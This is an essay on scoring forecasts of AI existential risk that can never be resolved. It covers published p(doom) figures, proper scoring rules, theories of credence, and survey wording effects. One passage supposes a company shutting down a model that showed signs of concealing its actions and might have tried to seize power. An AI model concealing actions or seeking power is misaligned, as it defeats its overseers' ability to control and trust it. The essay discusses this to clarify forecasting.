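# Eliciting and scoring probabilities for AI risk claims that will never be resolved

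## Why some AI risk claims can never be checked

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have stated a probability, informally called p(doom), that it will kill everyone or do some other harm on the scale of civilization. Anyone can compare a meteorologist's 30% chance of rain with the next day's weather, and after a few hundred days it is fairly clear whether the meteorologist is any good. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because no one would be left to make the comparison. Other claims about AI risk are impossible to check for different reasons. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have proposed ways to reward or judge such forecasts without an outcome, and how well these work depends a good deal on the kind of claim and the purpose of the score.

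### What the published numbers refer to

Estimates of existential risk from AI range from under 1% to nearly 100%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who added that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Group medians tend to be lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that in a 2022 tournament the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were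 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% across 241 language models.

This spread comes partly from disagreement about the future and partly from people answering different questions. Two of the most quoted figures, both from the AI company Anthropic, show how much the question matters.

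In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This is more definite than most such statements because it names an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline, roughly September 2036. But ">10%" gives only a minimum, so 11% and 90% both satisfy it. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models low, so the number concerns systems that nobody has built yet. GDN Online adds that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, which matters for settling the claim as well as for believing it. If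 a person used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, some people would count that as AI killing all humans and some would not.

In September 2025, an interviewer on stage asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) describes the 25% as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", but that interpretation is the outlet's, not Amodei's. In a post about the exchange, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025), the interviewer asks for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei's earlier range of 10–25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International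 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A summary of Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) gives the same range as the chance of "civilizational collapse".

Amodei's 25% is at most an upper bound on the probability of extinction, if extinction counts as one of the ways for things to go really badly. The two parts of the answer also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that goes moderately well and suggests that Amodei was making a rough division rather than defining an event. Hubinger's 10% is for a much narrower claim with a deadline, so Hubinger could be far more worried than Amodei, even though headlines that put the two numbers side by side make Amodei look more pessimistic.

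### Claims that resist checking

A person's *credence* in a claim is how strongly they believe it, stated as a probability. *Resolution* is the public settling of a forecasting question as true or false. A claim is *unresolvable* here if no one will establish whether it is true in time to score forecasts of it, or at all. A claim about AI can be unresolvable in at least five ways, some more hopeless than others.

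**Extinction.** An extinction claim with a deadline can resolve as false but never as true. If Hubinger's claim is false, that will be obvious in September 2036 and anyone who gave a probability can be scored, but if it is true, no forecasters or scorers will be left. This is a bigger problem for scoring than it may sound, as the arithmetic below shows. The exact threshold for extinction makes little difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which no living human remains. Forecasting tournaments have used a population below 5,000, but a few thousand survivors would presumably not be scoring forecasts. A catastrophe question can resolve either way, because forecasters commonly define catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which can leave most people alive.

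Claims about events decades away will resolve, probably with someone around to read the answer, but too late for it to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert credences in an AI catastrophe by 2100. A panelist who was 40 at the time of that survey would be 114 when the question closed. Over that span, paying forecasters for accuracy is meaningless, and so is expecting them to learn from their mistakes. Policymakers cannot wait that long either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) observes that rigorous answers to the most important questions may take decades, and "by then we may have dallied too long."

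Adding the word "permanent" to a claim that would resolve far in the future can make it impossible to confirm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If humans had lost control of their future by 2100, an observer could confirm the loss but not its permanence, since people might regain control in 2150.

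Some claims can never be checked because they depend on a counterfactual. If governments stop the training of more powerful models for five years and no disaster follows, no one will ever be able to check whether one would have happened without the pause. Klainerman mentions a reported estimate of this kind: Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If governments do regulate, the condition fails and the 70% can never be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate credences for a world of slow AI progress and a world of rapid progress, and the institute concluded that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely. At most one of those worlds will exist, so even if someone eventually checks one of the credences, no one will ever observe the ratio.

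Some AI risk claims are too vague to check. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that there is now "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement gives no probability or date, and people could disagree in good faith about whether control had been lost. A numerical threshold does not always fix this. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged the chance of outcomes involving more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Anyone can count deaths and dollars, but any one of the three conditions is enough. To rule that nothing catastrophic happened, a judge would also have to rule out the intangible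 impacts, and it is hard to see how.

A vague claim can never be resolved as written, but its author can often replace it with one that can, for example by letting a panel decide. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents gave the probability that before 2100 more than half of the institute's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Such a vote is easy to count, but it is a different event from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and people soon confuse the two. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the same panel, the institute at first published experts' forecasts of a panel vote as though they were probabilities about the state of AI, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

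**Hidden facts.** Suppose a company shuts down a model after finding signs that it was concealing its actions. Would the model have tried to seize power if it had run for another month? This resembles the question about the pause, but the evidence is better because the model's dispositions were real features of the system. If the company kept a copy, researchers with better tools might one day identify them. Some hidden facts may therefore come to light late, but others are lost when the company deletes the model. The most direct test would be to let the model run and watch it, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk is partly a claim about hidden facts. Even if those models are retired without incident, we couldn't tell whether the risk was low or whether it was larger and we were lucky.

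### How scoring works when the outcome is known

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecaster's report and the outcome and returns a number. Let $q$ be the reported probability, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference,

$$(q - x)^2,$$

and lower is better. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: $\ln q$ if the event occurs and $\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Its values are zero or negative, and higher is better.

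Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters do best, on average and by their own lights, when they report their true credence. Take someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe by some date is 10%. If this person reports $q$, the Brier score they should expect is

$$0.1\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9\,q^2 = (q - 0.1)^2 + 0.09.$$

The 0.09 doesn't depend on what the person reports. The other term is zero at $q = 0.1$ and positive everywhere else, so any answer other than the honest one makes the expected score worse. The expected log score is $0.1 \ln q + 0.9 \ln(1-q)$, which is also best at $q = 0.1$.

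| Report, with a true credence of 10% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | minus infinity |
| 2% | 0.0964 | −0.409 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 25% | 0.1125 | −0.398 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | −0.693 |

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between report and outcome, the same person would expect to lose $0.1 + 0.8q$, and the best report would be zero. A tournament with that rule would give people with a 10% credence in catastrophe an incentive to report no risk.

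The two proper rules also differ in how much they penalize misreporting small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses only about 0.00008 in expected Brier score, but about 0.014 in expected log score. Much of the debate about AI extinction involves probabilities this small, and Karger and colleagues list choosing a rule that encourages fine distinctions among them as one of the main design problems for tournaments on existential risk.

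Proper scoring rules reward honest reports only if the forecaster is scored whether or not the event happens. This condition can hold for a catastrophe, but it fails for extinction, which leaves nobody to score the forecast. If a forecaster's credence in extinction is 10% and they report probability $q$, the expected Brier score loses its term for the event happening and becomes $0.9\,q^2$. The best report is then zero, even though the forecaster believes the risk is 10%. The same holds for every credence short of certainty, and for the log score. A forecaster who always reports zero will have a perfect record whenever anyone survives to check it.

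### What a score is for

People score forecasts to encourage honesty and effort, to learn which forecasters are better, and to show that a particular probability is accurate. When hundreds of questions have resolved, a single Brier score serves all three purposes reasonably well, so people can easily forget that they are separate.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their honest beliefs, but it can't reliably show which of them is more accurate from a single trial, which is all that extinction offers. Suppose the true chance of some event is 10%, Ann reports 10% and Bob reports 1%. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and Bob scores better than Ann (0.0001 against 0.01) despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Bob would still score better about 35% of the time over ten independent questions of the same kind, and about 11% of the time over fifty.

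A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that extinction can occur despite a low estimate of its probability, and that survival can occur after someone judged it unlikely. The usual evidence is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts, and even good calibration is not enough. If one in ten events on a list happens, a person who answers 10% for every item is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely. For AI extinction, evidence of calibration has to come from other questions, such as those about elections or benchmark results, and showing that skill at those carries over requires a further argument.

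Superforecasters earn their rank on questions that close within months or a few years. That ranking gives them no reason to think hard about a question about 2100 that will never be scored. Karger and colleagues want to supply a reason by adding silver-standard metrics, which measure how well forecasters predict one another's judgments, to the gold standard of accuracy about events. The silver metrics can give feedback within days, but they advise trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict observable outcomes. This caution seems right, because two teams who had read the same mistaken book about AI could work hard, answer honestly and predict each other almost perfectly, yet both be wrong about the risk.

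## What a probability means when no one can check the claim

A scoring rule rewards people for reporting their credence, but it doesn't explain what a credence of 10% is, or how it differs from a credence of 5% or a vague feeling of worry. Philosophers usually explain credence in terms of bets, which is awkward for extinction because nobody could collect the winnings. Some instead explain it in terms of accuracy, which requires the claim to be true or false but doesn't require anyone to find out which. Neither explanation gives any reason to trust a particular person's 10%, and the best-known critics of AI extinction forecasts have concentrated on this problem.

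### Credence as a betting price

Frank Ramsey set out the betting account in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He thought of beliefs as things people act on. Someone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough. So the odds a person will accept on a claim show how strongly they believe it. Ramsey considered this method sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich, some people dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet can change a person's opinion. His full theory therefore uses people's choices among gambles to work out both how strongly they believe things and how much they value the outcomes.

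The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar account. *On the Probability Concept* (de Finetti, 1933) also begins with the practical role of conjectures, which everyone uses to reason and to control their actions. In his view, a probability is always someone's opinion, and there is no true probability of rain or extinction for that opinion to match.

Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person's credence in the claim is the price $p$ at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who buys $S$ tickets at that price gains

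$$S\,(v - p),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

A person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.20 to receive $1 and lose 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that people are safe from Dutch books exactly when their credences obey the laws of probability. Such credences are called *coherent*.

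Coherence is a weak requirement. A person can coherently give extinction 10% and survival 90%, or 0.001% and 99.999%. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, explains that de Finetti refused to add a rule for choosing between such opinions because he was offering a logic for uncertain beliefs and did not aim to say which beliefs are reasonable.

### Bets that never pay

The 20-cent loss is certain only if one of the tickets eventually pays. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, examine what happens when neither does. One of their examples is a claim about exactly how many raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. They prove that the only coherent price for a ticket on such a claim is zero, because the buyer gets nothing back in any future the bettors can reach.

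Suppose the claim is that the number of raindrops in a past storm was even. Most people would put this at about 50%, but a bet on "even" or "odd" is worthless because neither will ever pay out. This is strange if prices are supposed to be credences. Flaminio and Hosni, in *De Finetti's bets on partially evaluated Kripke frames*, conclude from a similar proof that no rational degree of belief can be defined for such a claim while the stakes are money, and they suggest that people might stake something immaterial, such as their word. A simpler conclusion is that people still have credences about the raindrops, but prices no longer measure them.

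Extinction by a deadline is a mixed case, because people can observe one of the two answers. Flaminio and colleagues discuss a bet of this kind, on whether a computer program will ever stop. The bettors may see it stop, but in their model nobody can ever reach a state of knowing that it will run forever. They leave the probability of such a claim undefined. An extinction ticket, which pays only when everyone is dead, is worth nothing to someone who thinks extinction unlikely and nothing to someone who is sure of it. (Some bets on the end of the world avoid this by paying the pessimist in advance.)

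De Finetti anticipated some of this trouble and restricted what could have a probability. Mundici (2021) quotes an early definition of an event as a statement whose truth or falsity is still unknown to us. De Finetti later added that people must fix in advance the circumstances that would verify or disprove the statement, so that bettors cannot argue about who won. How much this rules out depends on whether someone must actually observe those circumstances. In a 1974 passage that Elliot quotes, de Finetti asks only for an observation that is "at least conceptually possible". Berkovitz (2012), in *The World According to de Finetti*, also thinks that de Finetti meant verification in principle.

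If so, extinction qualifies, because a search of the whole planet that finds nobody is easy to describe, even though no human could carry it out. The raindrop count also qualifies, but Paul Christiano's "irreversible loss of control" does not, at least until someone defines it more precisely.

Another version of the Dutch book argument depends much less on money. Ramsey pointed out that people with incoherent credences would choose differently depending on how the same options were described. If one ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and another pays $1 if it is false, the pair is worth exactly $1, so someone who pays $1.20 for both values the same dollar at two different prices. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note written in 1929, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of credence and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on acting to maximise expected utility.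 The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that coherence arguments have more force than many critics have granted.

If inconsistency is the real fault, hypothetical bets are enough to expose it. We can ask what a person would pay for a bet on the claim if a reliable judge were going to settle it. For extinction, this means imagining a bettor who survives it and still values money. That is an odd thing to imagine, but giving 60% to extinction and 60% to survival seems just as confused whether or not anyone could profit from it.

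### Accuracy without an observer

De Finetti came to prefer a method with no betting opponent, partly because an opponent might exploit superior information. In the later method, a person states a credence and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between it and the outcome, which is the Brier score up to a constant. The philosophers James Joyce, in a 1998 paper, and Richard Pettigrew, in a 2016 book, developed a related argument that needs no penalty. They treat such a score as a measure of how far a person's beliefs are from the truth. They argue that it is irrational to keep a set of credences if another set would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

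Take the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 again. If the claim is true, the two Brier scores add up to

$$(0.6-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.$$

If the claim is false, the two terms swap places and the total is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$ in both cases, so we know they are more accurate without knowing whether the claim is true. More generally, if the two credences add up to $1 + e$, lowering each by $e/2$ reduces the total by $e^2/2$ whether the claim is true or false. If the credences already add up to 1, no other pair scores better in both cases.

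The argument works well for extinction. In September 2036, either some humans will be alive or none will, even if nobody is there to notice, so Evan Hubinger's claim will be true or false just as a claim about tomorrow's rain will be.

The argument does depend on how one measures accuracy. If the penalty is the unsquared distance between credence and truth, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get the same total penalty, 1.0, as credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Defenders of the argument can reply that this is a bad measure because it is not a proper scoring rule. The log score is proper and, like the Brier score, favors the coherent pair, with a total penalty of about 1.39 compared with 1.43 for the incoherent pair.

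Berkovitz raises a different objection on de Finetti's behalf. De Finetti valued probabilities only as a guide to decisions, so he would have had no reason to avoid an incoherent belief if nobody could verify its consequences, even in principle. Joyce and Pettigrew would disagree, because they think accuracy is worth having for its own sake. I suspect the dispute matters little for extinction, because a government with a badly mistaken credence could make a decision that kills people, and that is a harm whether or not anyone survives to trace the mistake.

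Counterfactuals are harder. Suppose that governments stop the training of more powerful models, and someone then says, "If they hadn't, AI would have killed everyone." Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like this is always true or false. If it has no truth value, there is no 1 or 0 to subtract from the credence, and its Brier score is undefined. In David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, this sentence and its opposite ("If they hadn't, AI would not have killed everyone") can both be false, because things might have gone either way. That gives a third possibility:

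| Credences in the counterfactual and its opposite | Total Brier score if exactly one is true | Total Brier score if both are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The pair 0.5 and 0.5 no longer beats 0.4 and 0.4 in every case, so the accuracy argument can't show that the two credences should add up to 1.

De Finetti's treatment of conditionals doesn't help to score a conditional claim whose antecedent turns out false. He held that such a conditional is neither true nor false but "null", like a bet that the parties call off, an idea that Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* traces to 1934 or earlier. The penalty for a credence $d$ in $E$ given $H$ is proportional to $H(E-d)^2$, where $H$ and $E$ are each 1 if true and 0 if false. If $H$ is false, the penalty is zero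 for every $d$, so credences of 1% and 99% get the same score.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think governments shouldn't rely on the ones people have offered for extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways.

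An inductive estimate is based on how often similar events have happened, as when an insurer uses the accident rate of similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as the similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

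A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model. Asteroid risk can be estimated this way because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to how widely answers varied in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the graph. These answers differed by at least a factor of 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

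Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks, though a good one might still be a reason to trust someone's judgment. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports every probability exactly, and the other does the same except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better log score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

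These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, about a hundred thousand are enough under either rule. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough, since around five of those events would happen and the second forecaster's reports imply ten. Detecting someone who says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in a million would take tens of thousands of questions. So this kind of exaggeration is detectable, though with difficulty, at least down to about 1%. The reference class problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise is more serious, because skill at forecasting rare coups and earthquakes may not carry over to AI.

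In a reply, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that people who refuse to give probabilities end up using words like "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Numbers also make it possible to compare how people would change their minds. In the reply's example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. The example unintentionally shows that numbers let us find inconsistencies without waiting for an extinction or a cyberattack. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's total estimate, so at least one of the numbers must change.

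The same reply cites the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is decent evidence that a crowd can forecast an unusual war, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast extinction, because the crowd will never be able to check those forecasts against an outcome.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) repeats the criticism, calling Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign." This would hardly have troubled de Finetti, who thought every probability was an opinion. Hubinger's number is meaningful as a report of what Hubinger believes. But the criticism does count against treating it as a measurement of AI, and against assuming that averaging many such numbers must produce something reliable, since the average will keep any bias the forecasters share.

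### Ranges instead of single numbers

The criticism applies more strongly to the precision of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that the theory of scoring rules assumes a single true belief, whereas a person's belief about something like human extinction from AI tends to be a wide range. The rules of de Finetti's betting set-up exclude such ranges. Flaminio and colleagues explain that the bookmaker must post one price for each claim and accept any bet on either side of it, because otherwise the prices might not reveal the bookmaker's sincere beliefs.

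Without that obligation, a person might buy a $1 ticket on some claim for a tenth of a cent or less, sell one for 10 cents or more, and decline to trade in between. Philosophers and statisticians call this an *imprecise credence* and represent it by an interval, here 0.1% to 10%, or by a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. An interval can distinguish 50% confidence that a well-tested coin will land heads from 50% confidence in a claim the person knows nothing about, where the single number is a poor summary of their evidence. Hubinger's ">10%" and Dario Amodei's earlier "10–25%" are written as intervals, though neither explained whether the range was meant as an imprecise credence.

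Intervals are hard to score. Rewarding ranges for containing the right answer encourages people to say 0–100%, while rewarding narrow ranges pushes them back towards a single number. Intervals also make some decisions harder. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would prevent an extinction valued at 100 units. The policy is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%, so an interval of 0.1% to 10% doesn't show whether to adopt it.

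A person can also be very unsure and still have a single credence. Someone who thinks it two-thirds likely that the risk is 0.1%, and one-third likely that it is 10%, should put the chance of extinction at about 3.4%, which is the report a proper scoring rule rewards. The median, 0.1%, is the wrong number for deciding whether to adopt the policy, because it ignores the one-in-three possibility that accounts for nearly all the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, however, that the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief. The case for an interval is stronger when the person can't defend the two-thirds and one-third weights either, which is probably common with AI extinction.

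Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In effect, governments would decide using an interval of probabilities and reject any policy that isn't beneficial at the bottom of it. A reader commenting on the essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such worries by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because a liberal state shouldn't do so based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

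That is a claim about legitimate government, and someone could accept or reject it whatever they think of the forecasts' quality. Governments that accept it must still rely on uncertain credences, because leaving AI developers alone is sensible only if the risk of doing so is low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim at least as hard to check as the estimates they criticise.

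Another comment on the essay points out that a single p(doom) averages over whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the risk with the restriction and the risk without it, and even a perfectly reliable p(doom) would not provide both. Similarly, astronomers who expected governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid could correctly put the chance of extinction by asteroid near zero, but concluding that nobody needs to deflect asteroids would be a disastrous mistake.

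## How the question is asked

Whoever asks for a credence chooses the event, the deadline, the form of the answer, any examples to show beside the question, and the people to ask. Each choice can change the result. Most of the known differences are modest, but in one survey a new answer format and a few examples changed the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

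### The event and the deadline

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, is more useful here than the 2024 round, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, because it included an experiment on wording. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but the cause and the deadline varied.

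| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the median probability for extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general. In the 2023 survey it was twice as high, at 10% compared with 5%, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the same two medians for the previous round. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. The gap is probably partly due to people answering in round numbers. Across the 2023 survey's questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending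 on the question, so a fairly small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Naming a cause may also make an event easier to imagine. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students estimated a 58% chance that a death was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

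The 100-year deadline did not change the median. Either AI researchers think nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Wording had a much larger effect on the same survey's questions about automation. The median respondent expected an even chance that machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047, but did not expect an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. The blog post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* argues that this contrast makes no sense and suggests that respondents may have thought of a "task" as something small and self-contained. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the forecast for machines that can do every task had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey. The gap between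 the two wordings was about five times as large as that shift, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by several deadlines. At its launch in 2025, the panel had about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public for comparison. Panelists answer a new set of questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning in writing. Each question comes with background material and rules for settling it. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median probabilities in May and June 2026 were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

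These figures work out at between 0.06% and 0.09% a year in all three periods. Such a steady rate is a little surprising, given that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Perhaps the experts expect defences to improve as fast as the dangers grow, or perhaps some of them chose one number and scaled it to the length of the period. The three medians may also come from different experts, so it is possible that no individual expert predicted a steady rate. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were about twice as high, at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

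Changing the definition of the event can matter far more than that. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that experts saw a 20% chance of AI doing something "catastrophic" within five years. This is nearly 70 times LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, a similar period. The 20% figure appears to come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts whose threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or certain other harms. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The two groups of experts also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

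According to the same article's headline, one in five scientists think AI "could develop dangerous capabilities". That resembles a different result in the study, where 21.6% of experts chose dangerous capabilities as one of their top three concerns. A headline can easily confuse a 20% chance of disaster with a fifth of experts being worried, though the two are almost unrelated.

Specialists also report vague answers as precise forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute introduces LEAP's medians by contrasting them with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei's answer was much vaguer than that, so the contrast makes the disagreement look larger and clearer than it is.

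### Percentages, odds and lightning

The factor of 750,000 comes from a survey of the public that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran alongside their 2022 tournament on existential risk. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

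The second version changed both the examples and the answer format, so either could explain the result. A person who thinks of percentages as whole numbers from 0 to 100 may use 5% to mean "unlikely". Someone who has just read about lightning may decide that extinction is less likely than that and choose a number well above 300,000. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one answering in percentages after seeing the examples and the other answering in odds without them.

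Lightning is also a poor comparison for extinction by 2100 unless the question states the time period. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for explaining small probabilities to the public, puts the chance of being a lightning victim in the United States at 1 in 280,000 for a single year, or about 1 in 3,800 over 74 years. Someone who compares one year of lightning risk with extinction risk over the rest of the century will start from a number that is far too small.

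AI Impacts doubts that the AI researchers whose median answer was 5% really believe in a much smaller probability. It argues that someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain this way. But members of the public who answered in percentages also had a median of 5%, and similar people gave 1 in 15 million when the question changed, which weakens the first argument.

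AI Impacts makes a better argument from the answers of researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These researchers had had more time to compare extinction with other rare events, but their estimates were similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher. This isn't conclusive, since people who are already worried are more likely to spend time on the subject. AI Impacts also points out that, as far as it knows, only one survey has found such a large effect, and that nobody has established that the smaller answers are more accurate.

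Other people's forecasts can serve as examples too. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. These estimates could have drawn the AI experts towards their median of 3%, but they can't easily explain why the superforecasters, who had the same material, ended up near 0.4%.

### Asking about very small probabilities

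Odds and logarithmic scales both let people express probabilities below 1%. A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space, so the distance between 0.01% and 0.1% is as large as the distance between 1% and 10%. On an ordinary slider from 0% to 100%, the distance between 0.01% and 0.1% is too small to see.

*The Improbability Scale* combines a logarithmic scale with familiar events. An event with probability $p$ gets the value $-\log_{10} p$, so each extra point means that the event is ten times less likely. Adding some estimates from surveys gives:

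| Event | Probability | Value on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a total of seven with two dice | 1 in 6 | 0.8 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, median AI researcher in 2023 | 1 in 20 | 1.3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, median LEAP expert | About 1 in 330 | 2.5 |
| Today being a given person's birthday | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Being a US lightning victim within a year | 1 in 280,000 | 5.4 |
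| Being dealt a royal flush | About 1 in 650,000 | 5.8 |
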